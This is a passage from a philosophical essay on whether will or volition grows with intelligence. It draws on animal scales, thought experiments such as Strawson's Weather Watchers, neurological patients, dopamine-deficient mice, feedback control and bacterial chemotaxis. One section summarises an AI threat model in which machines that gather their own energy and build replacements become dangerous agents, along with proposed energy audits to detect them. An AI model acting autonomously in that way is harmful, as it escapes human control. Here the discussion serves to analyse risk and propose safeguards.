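| 1.1 Modal value-driven automata | Do its goals change with conditions? | Single-celled organisms, insects, Pac-Man ghosts |
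| 2.0 Pavlovian organisms | Does it learn new things to approach or avoid? | Simple animals that learn preferences |
| 2.1 Ideational organisms | Can it do a task that needs working memory? | Animals that keep a vanished cue in mind |
| 2.2 Recollective organisms | Can it do a task that needs long-term memory? | Animals that remember past events |
| 2.3 Deliberative organisms | Can it evaluate several possibilities without acting? | Animals that navigate complex spaces |
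| 3.0 Social organisms | Does it send social signals and respond to them selectively? | Rats, dogs, horses |
| 3.1 Manipulative organisms | Can it pick up objects and move them? | Monkeys, apes |
| 3.2 Symbolic organisms | Does it use a language with syntax? | People before writing |
| 3.3 Cultural organisms | Does it store knowledge in external symbols? | Modern people |

Chadderdon thinks volition starts at level 1.0, with the thermostat. The ghosts in Pac-Man rank slightly higher because they have two goals. They normally chase the player, but they flee once the player has eaten a power pellet. Neither the thermostat nor the ghosts can find means to ends across varied circumstances. If Chadderdon is right to credit them with volition, then the lowest grade of volition does not require intelligence.

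Chadderdon also reverses the usual question and says that volition is necessary for intelligence. This implies that intelligence is sufficient for volition, since anything intelligent must then have it. Chess programs complicate this claim. They search and evaluate possible moves before playing, much as a deliberative organism would at level 2.3, but Chadderdon says they could arguably rank at 0.0, alongside rocks, because they often sit idle until someone presses a key. To keep the sufficiency claim, he has to deny that such programs are truly intelligent. He does describe systems that only process information as unconvincing examples of intelligence.

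The order of the questions also affects an animal's score. An octopus handles objects skilfully but has little social life, so it might stop at the question about social signals and get no credit for that skill. The upper part of the scale seems to measure how closely an animal resembles a primate at least as much as how well it makes decisions. Chadderdon accepts that volition has several dimensions and that a single scale has to simplify them.

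### Is the pattern true by definition?

Volition and intelligence may rise together on these scales only because the levels were defined in terms of intelligence. Chadderdon's questions about memory and the evaluation of possibilities could also appear in an intelligence test. According to Penguin Random House's description of Tomasello's book, each new form of agency brought more complex planning, decision-making and control of behaviour. If better planning counts as more volition by definition, we can't treat the correlation between them as a discovery about animals.

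This problem came up in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) sketched a curve on which agency rises with intelligence, then suggested that AI could break the pattern by lending its intelligence to others, as a forklift lends strength. In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that intelligence and agency are different but closely related. He described intelligence as something like understanding and predicting the world, and agency as something like pursuing goals coherently through long sequences of action.

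A critic summarized Kokotajlo's fuller definition of agency as the ability to represent plans and act on them. The critic agreed that more intelligence means more agency under this definition, but asked why anyone should adopt it, especially for computer programs and robots. Kokotajlo replied that if they agreed on this, they might not disagree at all, and asked what other notion of agency the critic had in mind.

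The critic proposed to count "anything that behaves like an error-correcting code", which is a code that detects and repairs damage to a message. Living things that try to stay alive would qualify, and so would two thermostats set to different temperatures in the same room. Error correction is close to goal-directed behaviour, the lowest grade of volition. Because a system can correct errors without having a plan, any link with intelligence would be a real finding. But the proposal provides no way to compare a person with a thermostat, and the scaling claim depends on such comparisons.

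The critic may also have conceded too much. If agency is the ability to represent plans and act on them, then it requires some intelligence, because a creature has to model its situation to plan. The necessity claim is then true by definition, but the scaling claim isn't, since a creature could understand a great deal and rarely act on it. The scaling claim would be true by definition only if every gain in understanding counted as a gain in agency, and Kokotajlo said that the two are different.

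### Ants, rocks and correlations

The critic's main counterexample was social insects. Ants and their relatives go to war, enslave their victims, raise livestock, and choose the best of several sites for a new nest. The critic argued that these feats depend on coordination among many insects, not on any individual's intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that ants are "quite agentic and also quite intelligent".

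The example is less clear than the critic supposed, because it pairs the agency of a colony with the intelligence of a single ant. If the colony chooses the nest site, we should compare its agency with its own intelligence, and a colony that can compare several sites may be fairly intelligent. A single ant may have little intelligence, but it also doesn't wage a war or choose a nest site by itself.

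They also disagreed about which things to count. Kokotajlo said that "intelligence and agency are independent" could mean that something can have a lot of one and little of the other without contradiction, which he accepted, or that the two are uncorrelated, which he denied. The critic answered that if we count individuals, social insects will dominate the sample and the correlation may turn out negative. Kokotajlo said that he didn't care about population sizes, but that if he did, rocks would outnumber everything. Rocks have neither intelligence nor agency, so including them makes the correlation positive. The critic replied that drawing conclusions from a correlation between two clusters is a statistical mistake.

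An example with invented scores shows how much the choice matters. Suppose four creatures have these scores for intelligence and agency: (4, 7), (5, 6), (6, 6) and (7, 5). The more intelligent creatures tend to have less agency, and the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to +1, is about −0.95. If we add four rocks at (0, 0), *r* becomes about +0.90. With only one rock, *r* is about +0.78. In both cases, *r* becomes positive only because all four creatures have more intelligence and more agency than a rock.

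The critic was therefore right about the rocks, but the same point counts against letting billions of ants determine the result. The scaling claim compares kinds of creature, so ten thousand ants of one species should not count as ten thousand pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo was more interested in how hard it is to produce one trait without the other, which counting animals cannot settle. A ranking from bacteria to people has a similar weakness to the sample with rocks, because its two ends can differ enormously even if will and intelligence are unrelated, or inversely related, among the animals in between.

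### Agency before cognition

Ali Hossaini, an engineering researcher at King's College London, argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025) that "evolution produced agency long before it produced intelligence." A bacterium captures energy from its surroundings and uses it to maintain and reproduce itself, which he thinks is enough to make it an agent with its own interest in survival. He contrasts bacteria with viruses, which are inert outside a living cell.

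Hossaini also gives examples of organisms that perform difficult tasks without reasoning. Bees can solve counting problems by flying past the targets in a way that simplifies what they see, and researchers who copied the method needed an artificial network of only four neurons. A slime mould, which has no brain, solved a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. Hossaini concludes that a machine could be dangerous without being very intelligent if it gathered its own energy and built its own replacements. He recommends standards that forbid machines from harvesting energy directly from the environment, and energy audits to detect any that have begun to act for themselves.

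The bacterium is stronger evidence for his view than the bee, because bees can apply an abstract rule to new objects and so are poor examples of agents without intelligence. His definition of a biological agent is as slanted as one based on planning, but in the opposite direction. It counts everything that metabolises and reproduces as an agent, and gives no obvious way to say that a dog is more of an agent than a bacterium. Elsewhere in the paper he defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, and it is much less clear that bacteria make decisions. Burge also credits very simple organisms with a primitive agency that requires no representation, but he doesn't claim that they choose between options.

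Defenders of the scaling claim can accept most of this and say that life had direction before it had intelligence, and that intelligence widened the range of ends and means. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) describes a sequence of this kind, from homeostasis, the regulation of an organism's internal state, through the search for information, memory and anticipation, to goals on a much larger scale. A bacterium can seek sugar in its immediate surroundings, a squirrel can store nuts for the winter, and a person can plant an oak for their grandchildren.

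This reply preserves the claim that volition increases with intelligence, but drops the claim that goal-directed behaviour requires intelligence. It also shows only that more intelligent creatures can pursue more goals. Someone who has devoted their life to one cause does not seem to have less will than someone with a dozen hobbies, and may have more self-control. The argument at the start of this section counted both alternatives and restraint as measures of volition, but a creature could gain in one while losing in the other.

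### What a fair measure would need

In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) proposes measuring the will by counting an organism's nested control loops. A loop is a mechanism that steers something toward a goal, and loops are nested when one sets the goals of another. He calls the total "will-nestedness", or *N*. It increases in five stages: self-maintenance, responding to what the organism perceives, selecting among actions, cognition, and a memory that supports a model of the self and lets the organism anticipate the results of actions.

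Counting loops is more promising than asking how well a creature plans, because a system could in principle have many layers of control and little understanding. But Farnsworth defines his last two stages by cognition, memory and anticipation, so creatures reach the top partly because they are intelligent. His third stage is a better place to look for a will that depends little on intelligence. *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, already shows simple learning and selects among actions.

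A fair test of whether volition increases with intelligence would have to score volition by what an animal does, regardless of the mechanism. Researchers could record how many different goals the animal pursues, how reliably it returns to them after a disturbance, and whether it can stop an action it has begun. They would have to report these scores separately, because restraint and range of goals may not go together. The test would also have to leave open the possibility that an intelligent animal scores badly on every measure.

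They would also need to measure intelligence with different tasks and make sure that every animal wanted the rewards. A bored animal would do badly on both sets of tests, and enough bored animals would make will and intelligence appear correlated even if they were not.

Finally, the researchers would have to choose their species before seeing any scores, decide whether to test individual ants or whole colonies, and allow for common descent. Ten monkey species that inherited both intelligence and volition from one ancestor are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Bees, octopuses and crows would be especially informative because their intelligence evolved largely separately from ours.

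## Could there be intelligent creatures that never act?

An intelligent animal that scored zero on every measure of volition would be strong evidence that intelligence can exist without volition. Nobody has found one, but we can imagine a world of dreamers who cannot act, with two kinds of inhabitant, picturers and yearners.

A hungry picturer notices fruit on a high branch. It vividly imagines climbing the trunk, then knocking the fruit down with a stick instead, and correctly works out that the stick would be quicker. It does neither, although nothing is holding it back, and it has never done anything. A yearner badly wants the fruit but cannot work out how to get it.

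Picturers are intelligent and have no will, so if they are possible, intelligence is not sufficient for volition. They would also show that a creature can represent its options without choosing between them. They don't count against the claim that intelligence is necessary for volition, because that claim is only about creatures that have a will.

Whether yearners are a counterexample to the necessity claim depends on what they do. A yearner that just sits under the tree and aches has neither intelligence nor volition, which all three claims allow. It shows at most that desire is not enough for a will. A yearner that keeps hurling itself at the trunk directs its behaviour at an end, however badly, so it has at least the lowest grade of volition. It would refute the necessity claim for that grade, but it is a clumsy agent rather than an impotent dreamer, so the picturers are the more interesting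 case.

### The Weather Watchers

The best-known intelligent creatures that never act are the Weather Watchers, imagined by the British philosopher Galen Strawson in *Mental Reality* (1994). The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes his description. These sentient beings live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in an objective, spatial world. But they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour, and their mental lives have no effects that anyone else could observe. Strawson adds that they "are not even disposed to behave in any way."

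A Watcher might see dark clouds in the west, expect rain by evening, hope that it comes, and feel disappointed when the wind changes. It never tries to do anything about the rain, and it has no suppressed urge to try.

Strawson was arguing about desire, not about whether intelligence brings volition. According to Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007), his target was "neobehaviourism", the assumption that a desire is inseparable from a disposition to act in ways other people could see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that he ties desire to pleasure instead. On his view, to want rain is, roughly, to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be raining and displeased when it doesn't. His first reason is that a state can be about something only in a conscious being, and pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. His second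 is that we can conceive of creatures that have these feelings but no dispositions to act, and such creatures would seem to want whatever would please them.

The first reason depends on Strawson's proposal, in an earlier chapter of the book, that only beings with experience have mental properties. On this view, a machine without experience cannot play chess in the full sense that a person can. Strawson calls the proposal an intuition, not an argument. It oddly implies that a motionless Watcher wants things but a machine that persistently pursues a target without feeling anything does not.

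### Is wanting a kind of trying?

Many philosophers would deny that the Weather Watchers want anything. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She set aside idle wishing, hoping and the mere feeling of desire, and said that the wanting she meant cannot exist in someone who does nothing toward getting the thing. A Watcher might wish for rain, but it could not want rain in her sense.

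The link between wanting and trying is too strict to serve as a full theory of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a mango but isn't trying to get one, because she has run out and can't face going to the shop. The usual fix is to define a desire as a disposition to act, which other desires, sleep or inconvenience can keep from showing. The simplest version of this theory implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, since she is disposed to do it. In a more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The encyclopedia describes the action-based view as the most widely held theory of desire.

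The action-based theory of desire has trouble with desires that a person cannot help fulfil by acting. People wish they had never been born, or that pi were rational. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, mentions a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted. If she does anything to prompt the apology, she fails to get what she wants. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, defends the theory against cases like this, arguing that the conflict disappears when we look closely at what such desires are for and when we ascribe them. Other defenders say these states are wishes, not desires.

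Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker respond that the Weather Watchers have no desires. As *On Desire 2018. Part 18* (2018) explains, they hold that anyone who desires something is disposed to perform an act when she thinks it would help her get what she desires. They add that there must be at least one act she has not ruled out as a way of getting it. This added condition does little to support their conclusion, because a Watcher that has never thought about acting hasn't ruled anything out. The Watchers do fail the original condition, which requires a disposition to act, but Strawson's example challenges that very requirement.

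*On Desire 2018. Part 19* takes a middle position, arguing that we can imagine the Watchers having desires but would never have grounds to say that they do, because we ascribe desires to explain what agents do. The post compares such desires to a force that another force always cancels exactly. But there may be other grounds for ascribing them. Strawson takes all beings with minds to be physical, so a visiting scientist could in principle examine a Watcher's brain and find states that change with the clouds.

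### What would happen if a Watcher had legs?

A defender of the action-based theory can say that the Watchers do have dispositions to act and lack only the opportunity, since a Watcher that had legs and believed that dancing brings rain would dance.

Strawson anticipated this reply. According to Milligan, Strawson answers that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent, because otherwise everything would have every disposition. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals in his body would also applaud if someone first arranged it into a person like him, but nobody thinks the heap is disposed to applaud.

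Milligan wants a tighter rule that also excludes changes in what a person believes is desirable and in what they believe would bring it about. Gandhi might have become a killer if he had come to think serial murder desirable, but that doesn't mean he was disposed to murder. At most, he was disposed to acquire that disposition under certain conditions. According to Milligan, the philosopher Michael Smith has suggested that this distinction is a quibble. Milligan replies that it matters in ethics, where we blame people for the character they have, not for the character they might have developed.

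Milligan seems right to exclude changes in beliefs about value, but excluding changes in beliefs about means is harder to defend. A commuter who wants to get home and doesn't know that a tunnel has reopened is surely disposed to use any route she thinks is open, and learning about the tunnel only changes which route that is. The careful version of the action-based theory describes this kind of disposition, so Milligan's rule comes close to excluding the theory by stipulation.

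Strawson's own rule is enough for the Watchers, provided we are clear about what a Watcher lacks. Suppose we give one legs and change nothing else. If it immediately tries to use them to get what it wants, its wants were already connected to trying, and it was more like a prisoner than a dreamer. If it hopes for shelter but stays in the hail, even though it knows about a cave ten steps away, it had no disposition to act. To make that Watcher move, we would have to connect its wanting to trying, and that connection would make it an agent. Strawson says that his creatures lack dispositions as well as limbs, so they are like the Watcher that stays in the hail.

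### Why the dispute about desire may not matter

The claim that intelligence is sufficient for volition fails if the Weather Watchers are intelligent, because they never act and have no will. This is true whether they want rain or, as their critics argue, want nothing.

To save the claim, its defenders have to argue that a creature with no dispositions to act couldn't be intelligent. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of belief in *Inquiry* (1984) could support such an argument. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A man who believes it is raining takes an umbrella if he wants to stay dry. If all belief is like this, the Watchers have no beliefs and so cannot model anything.

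But belief is also connected to evidence. A Watcher's state could count as the expectation of rain because dark clouds produce it, because it leads to the further expectation of puddles, and because it disappears when the sky clears. The state could also be wrong, as when the clouds pass without rain. None of this requires the Watcher to do anything, such as take an umbrella. Desire may not require action either. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desiring something with using representations of it to drive learning from reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this theory allows desires in a creature that by nature can neither move nor feel, though it adds that this is likely to seem outlandish to anyone who hasn't looked at the neuroscience.

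Roughley agrees with Strawson that creatures can want things without being moved to act by their wants. If so, he argues, creatures that feel no pleasure should be able to want things too. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note when it meets them. On his view, to want something is to have the attitude that a person could express by saying "let it be the case". He gives the example of cleaners who want to empty an office bin, though nobody supposes that they are looking forward to it or that the full bin has been making them miserable.

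Roughley thinks belief is the one capacity the Watchers cannot lose if they are to go on wanting things, because a creature can want something to be the case only if it has some conception of things being the case. If Roughley is right, the yearners could be hopeless at finding means to ends, but they would still have to represent the fruit and grasp the difference between having it and not having it. Wanting would then require representation, though not much intelligence.

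### Could a dreamer avoid acting in thought?

The Weather Watchers differ from the picturers in that Strawson rules out only their public behaviour. Milligan notes that this does not cover such things as mental arithmetic. A Watcher might decide to stop worrying about a storm and think about last summer's sunshine instead. It might try to work out the average rainfall for March, get bored and give up. If directing one's own thoughts counts as volition, such a Watcher has a will but no way of showing it.

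Some psychologists have thought that this inner control is central to volition. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, called effort of attention the essential phenomenon of will. If he was right, the Weather Watchers are a counterexample to the claim that intelligence brings the capacity for outward action, but they leave open whether it brings a will.

A true picturer would have to be passive in thought as well. Images of the stick and the trunk would come to it, along with the conclusion that the stick is quicker, but it could neither call them up nor hold on to them. It isn't obvious that a creature could be intelligent in this way, but ordinary life suggests that a good deal of intelligent thought happens by itself. Strawson describes someone who is stuck on a problem, goes on holiday, doesn't think about the problem while away, and comes home knowing how to proceed.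 Strawson says that even when he writes a sentence, he just waits for the right words to come.

These examples show that single steps of reasoning need no act of will, but not that a whole intellect could work without one, keeping to a problem when something more vivid came along. The person on holiday had already worked hard at the problem, and the writer had decided to write and could reject the words that came. The idea of an intellect without will contains no obvious contradiction, and a sufficiently orderly stream of uninvited thoughts would seem to meet the definition of intelligence. However, a creature that thought this way would be stranger than the one Strawson described.

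### Would evolution build a dreamer?

Even if intelligent creatures that never act are possible, we should not expect to find them in nature. Brains take a lot of energy to grow and run. Natural selection can favour such an organ only if it helps its owner survive or reproduce, and an accurate picture of the world does neither until it changes what the owner does. A creature that sees the best way to the fruit but never moves starves as quickly as a neighbour that sees nothing, and it burns more energy. Any lineage of such creatures should therefore lose the ability to picture the world or die out.

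The sea squirt fits this reasoning. Its larva has a simple brain and swims until it finds a place to settle. It then attaches itself there for life and absorbs much of its larval nervous system.

Pierson and Trout (2005), in *What is Consciousness For?*, make a similar argument about consciousness. They propose that the ultimate function of consciousness is to make volitional movement possible, and that every conscious organism, unless something has impaired it, can will at least some of its actions. Conscious experience informs attention, and the organism can change its movements by holding its attention on something for longer than its brain would automatically. They illustrate this with two zebras that see a lion. One can only run, and it runs straight into a herd of elephants. The other keeps its attention on a faint image of freezing in place, which gives it a chance to stand still.

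Pain is one of their better examples. They ask why animals would have evolved to feel pain if they could respond to it only automatically. They make the same point about representation, asking, "What good is 'aboutness' if you cannot choose?" A reflex needs only a chain of physical causes, so in their view a state that is about a lion would add nothing to it.

Their hypothesis explicitly assumes free will in the libertarian sense, on which a willed act is neither random nor the inevitable result of earlier events. They accept that this requires a new force of nature or a radically new property of a known one. They defend the assumption by appealing to our experience of choosing, and by arguing that determinism undermines itself because determinists would believe their theory whether or not it was true. That doesn't follow, because a determined belief could still depend on the evidence, just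 as a thermometer's reading is fully determined and still depends on the temperature.

The argument about aboutness is much weaker without the libertarian assumption. A deterministic zebra could compare running with freezing and do whichever looked safer, and a representation of the elephants would help it. Pierson and Trout reply that no program can foresee every contingency, but neither can volition, and a zebra only needs to do better than its rivals. Their argument is also about consciousness, not intelligence, so it would not rule out an intelligent creature that pictured the world but had no experience.

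The general selection argument doesn't need libertarian free will, but it shows only that representations must have affected behaviour in the past, not that anyone willed the behaviour. Selection might favour an animal's ability to forecast a cold night because the forecast makes its fur thicken. The behaviour need not even belong to the creature that makes the forecast. A rooted creature's skin might darken automatically when it expects a storm, so that its mobile relatives know to take shelter. Selection could favour increasingly accurate forecasts in the rooted creature because its relatives carry many of the same genes.

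The argument also applies only to creatures that evolved. A designer can build an accurate model of the world into a device that never has to act on it, because the designer intends to use the model. For example, a person can turn the handle of an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, to predict eclipses. The selection argument does not rule out building an artificial system that is intelligent and, like the orrery, never has to act on the information it holds.

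### People who stop acting

Natural selection also cannot prevent injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neurological injuries might have left some real people without dispositions to act, like Strawson's creatures.

Patients with locked-in syndrome still want to move and try to, so they are not examples of intelligent creatures that never act. The syndrome, which a brainstem stroke can cause, paralyses almost the whole body but leaves the person awake and thinking clearly, often able to move only their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) by blinking his left eyelid as an assistant recited the alphabet. He still had the will to act, and would have used his limbs if they had been restored. Milligan likewise argues that paralysed people in general remain agents, and that part of their frustration is having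 dispositions that don't lead to actions.

For the same reason, ordinary sleepers don't qualify. The body paralyses most of its muscles during the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams. People with a disorder that removes this paralysis may punch and kick along with their dreams.

People with auto-activation deficit come much closer to being intelligent creatures that never act. In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (1984), the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients who had recovered from toxic damage to the brain. They had normal intellectual abilities and little or no difficulty moving. They could act when someone prompted them, but did almost nothing when left alone. A 1989 paper described eight patients who had also lost their drive but kept their intellect. They had damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia,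 deep structures that help to start and select actions. French neurologists also reported a man who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin mowing, until his son told him to move.

*Disconnecting force from money* (2008), by Liane Schmidt and colleagues, tested where the process breaks down by comparing 13 people with auto-activation deficit with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as the experimenters told them to. In another, squeezing harder won them a larger share of a varying sum of money. The people with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the other group, and their skin's sweat response showed that they registered the different sums, but they did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake. The process broke down between recognizing the value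 of a reward and acting to get it.

These patients are the best evidence that a person can keep their intelligence and lose much of their will, which counts against any version of the scaling claim that ties the two closely within an individual. They don't refute the sufficiency claim, because a man who mows the lawn when his son tells him to is still directing his behaviour at an end. He has lost the ability to start acting, but not his whole capacity for volition. An intelligence test also supplies the prompt these patients need, so a normal score shows only how well they think when prompted.

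It is less clear what they think when nobody asks. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (Smaranda Leu-Semenescu and colleagues, 2013) reports on 13 people with the condition. Six said their minds were completely blank when they were awake and unprompted, one reported a partial blank, and six reported none. When woken from the stage of sleep linked to vivid dreams, only 31 per cent reported any mental content, compared with 92 per cent of healthy participants, and their dreams were short and plain. So about half of these patients are unlike picturers, because their thoughts stopped along with their actions. This suggests that starting a train of thought and starting a movement may depend on some of the same mechanisms. The six who reported no blank are closer to the thought experiment.

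Patients with akinetic mutism are more severely affected. They lie awake, and their eyes may follow people around the room, but they hardly speak or move even though they are not paralysed. In 1983 the neurologists Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who entered this state after a stroke and later recovered. She said that she had not spoken because she had nothing to say, and that her mind had been empty. Her account suggests that she was thinking too little to be a Weather Watcher, though an observer might have taken her for one.

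All these patients also grew up with working wills, so they cannot show that intelligence could develop without one. Some evidence suggests that it would develop badly. Pierson and Trout cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel. One kitten walked and the other rode in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that controlled their own movements learned to perceive better than the ones that were carried. A creature rooted to the ground from birth might therefore never understand the world as objective and spatial, as the Watchers do, unless it was born with that understanding.

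### Mice that starve beside their food

Animal experiments can distinguish more clearly than brain injuries between knowing about a reward and pursuing it. In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995), Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. The mice were born in the expected numbers, but a few weeks later they became inactive and stopped eating, and without treatment they starved with food in reach. Within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, they moved and ate more than normal mice did, so their circuits for feeding had developed even though the mice had not been using them.

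The mice might have been yearners, which wanted the food but couldn't work out how to get it. But Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues (2005) later trained dopamine-deficient mice to find food in a T-shaped maze, using caffeine to get them moving. They concluded that mice can like a reward and learn where it is without dopamine, but need dopamine to seek it. That makes the mice more like picturers, although nobody knows whether a starving mouse pictures anything. Dopamine-deficient mice also move poorly in general, so some of what looks like a missing will may be difficulty moving.

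## Can a creature pursue a goal it does not represent?

Strawson's hypothetical Weather Watchers represent a great deal but pursue no goals. Some machines, and the billions of bacteria in every human gut, are plausible examples of the opposite: they pursue goals without representing them. If any of these also lacks intelligence, then intelligence is not necessary for goal-directed behaviour, the lowest grade of volition.

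### Purpose as feedback

The modern argument began with research on anti-aircraft guns. During the Second World War, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They then wrote an essay about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

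Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, start from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a series of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically. They argue that some machines have purposes too, such as a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock has no purpose because its motion, though orderly, isn't directed toward a final condition.

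The torpedo depends on negative feedback, a four-step loop in which a system's distance from its goal determines how it acts next to reduce that distance.

1. A sensor measures the present state.
2. The system compares this with the target. The difference is the error.
3. The error determines the system's output.
4. The output changes the state, along with anything else that affects it, and the sensor measures again.

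Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and the air outside is at 10°C. Every five minutes, the room gains 1 degree if the heater is on and loses 5 per cent of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outside. The room's next temperature is *T* + *h* − 0.05(*T* − *T*ₒ), where *T* is its current temperature, *T*ₒ is the temperature outside, and *h* is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The heater is on whenever the error, 20 − *T*, is above zero.

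| Minutes | Temperature (°C) | Error | Heater | Change over the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.00 | +2.00 | On | +0.60 |
| 5 | 18.60 | +1.40 | On | +0.57 |
| 10 | 19.17 | +0.83 | On | +0.54 |
| 15 | 19.71 | +0.29 | On | +0.51 |
| 20 | 20.23 | −0.23 | Off | −0.51 |
| 25 | 19.71 | +0.29 | On | +0.51 |

The room now stays close to 20°C, with the heater on about half the time. If the air outside cools to 5°C, the heater runs about three quarters of the time and the room still stays within a degree of the setting. A timer that ran the heater half the time would do just as well in the milder weather, but in the colder weather the room would cool to about 15°C. The thermostat makes up for the cold without measuring the outside temperature or containing any model of the weather.

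Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish feedback that involves prediction from feedback that doesn't. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Prediction seems much like representation, so the amoeba is the better example of a creature that pursues a goal it does not represent.

### The cat at the empty mouse hole

Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation to "another object or event", and say signals from the goal must guide the behaviour at some point. Some pursuits fit this description well. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, Ball (2023) describes a film from the 1950s in which a human immune cell crawls after a zigzagging bacterium, catches it and engulfs it. The bacterium is a real object, and its chemical trail presumably guides the cell.

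But people can seek things that do not exist, as the American philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their account in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), but Israel Scheffler returned to the problem in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). A cat may crouch at a mouse hole that has no mouse in it. The cat is waiting for a mouse, yet no mouse sends it signals, and it can't reach a definite relation to a mouse that isn't there. The obvious explanation is that the cat mistakenly represents a mouse as being in the hole.

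This refutes the 1943 definition, but a small change fixes it for many cases. The thermostat receives no signals from its goal either, since its signals come from the room at its current 18°C, and the room at 20°C does not exist. We could therefore define a goal as the condition in which the system stops correcting itself, whether or not that condition ever comes about. By this definition, a thermostat in a house with no roof still has a goal, even if the house never reaches 20°C.

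The repair works less well for the cat, which might stop waiting if a mouse appeared, if its owner filled a bowl with cream, or if it fell asleep. Scheffler also raised a version of this difficulty, that behaviour alone may fit several goals at once. The American philosopher Larry Wright offered a way to choose among them in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). On his account, a creature acts for the sake of a result if it acts as it does because acting that way tends to bring about that result. Waiting at holes has often brought cats mice and rarely cream, and this history could explain why the cat waits, even if it has no mouse in mind.

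Past success cannot explain every pursuit. Alchemists spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone, which nobody had ever found, so they must have represented it in some way. The missing-goal problem therefore shows that a pursuit requires representation when neither the present surroundings nor past success can pick out its object. The cat may or may not need a representation. If it saw a mouse run into the hole an hour ago, and the mouse has since left by another exit, the cat probably has a false representation of that mouse. If it sits at every hole it passes, habit may be enough to explain its behavior.

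### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims toward sugars and amino acids although it cannot steer. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports measurements of its swimming, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the chemistry that controls that movement.

1. The cell has six to eight flagella, stiff filaments that rotate like corkscrews. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run, which lasts about a second and covers about 35 micrometres.
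2. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new direction, on average 68 degrees from the old one.
3. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractants, such as sugars. Binding makes an enzyme called CheA less active.
4. CheA attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which in that form makes the flagella turn clockwise. When the receptors bind more attractant, the cell has less of this signal and runs for longer before it tumbles.
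5. Meanwhile, one enzyme adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another removes them. After a rise in attractant, the receptors gain methyl groups until CheA is as active as it was before.

The fifth step gives the cell a short memory. Methylation lags behind changes in concentration, so it reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the concentration now. The two have opposite effects on CheA. If the concentration is rising, binding is ahead of methylation and the cell keeps swimming. If the concentration is steady, at any level, the two effects cancel out and the cell tumbles at its usual rate.

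*Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* models this memory as lasting 4τ, where τ is the average duration of a run. The model gives the concentration sensed *t* seconds ago a weight proportional to sin(π*t*/2τ). The weights are positive for the more recent half of the period and negative for the earlier half, and they add up to zero, so the cell in effect subtracts what it sensed earlier from what it sensed more recently.

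The subtraction is enough to get the cell to food. Suppose a cell swims at 30 micrometres a second and can go only directly toward the food or directly away from it. Its runs last 1.5 seconds when the water is getting richer and 1 second when it isn't. After one run each way, the cell is 15 micrometres closer to the food. The two runs and two tumbles take 2.7 seconds, so the cell approaches at about 5.6 micrometres a second, even though half its runs are in the wrong direction.

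A longer memory might not help much, because collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. The cell compares concentrations over time because swimming bacteria are too small to compare them at their two ends, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that some bacteria on surfaces can make that comparison.

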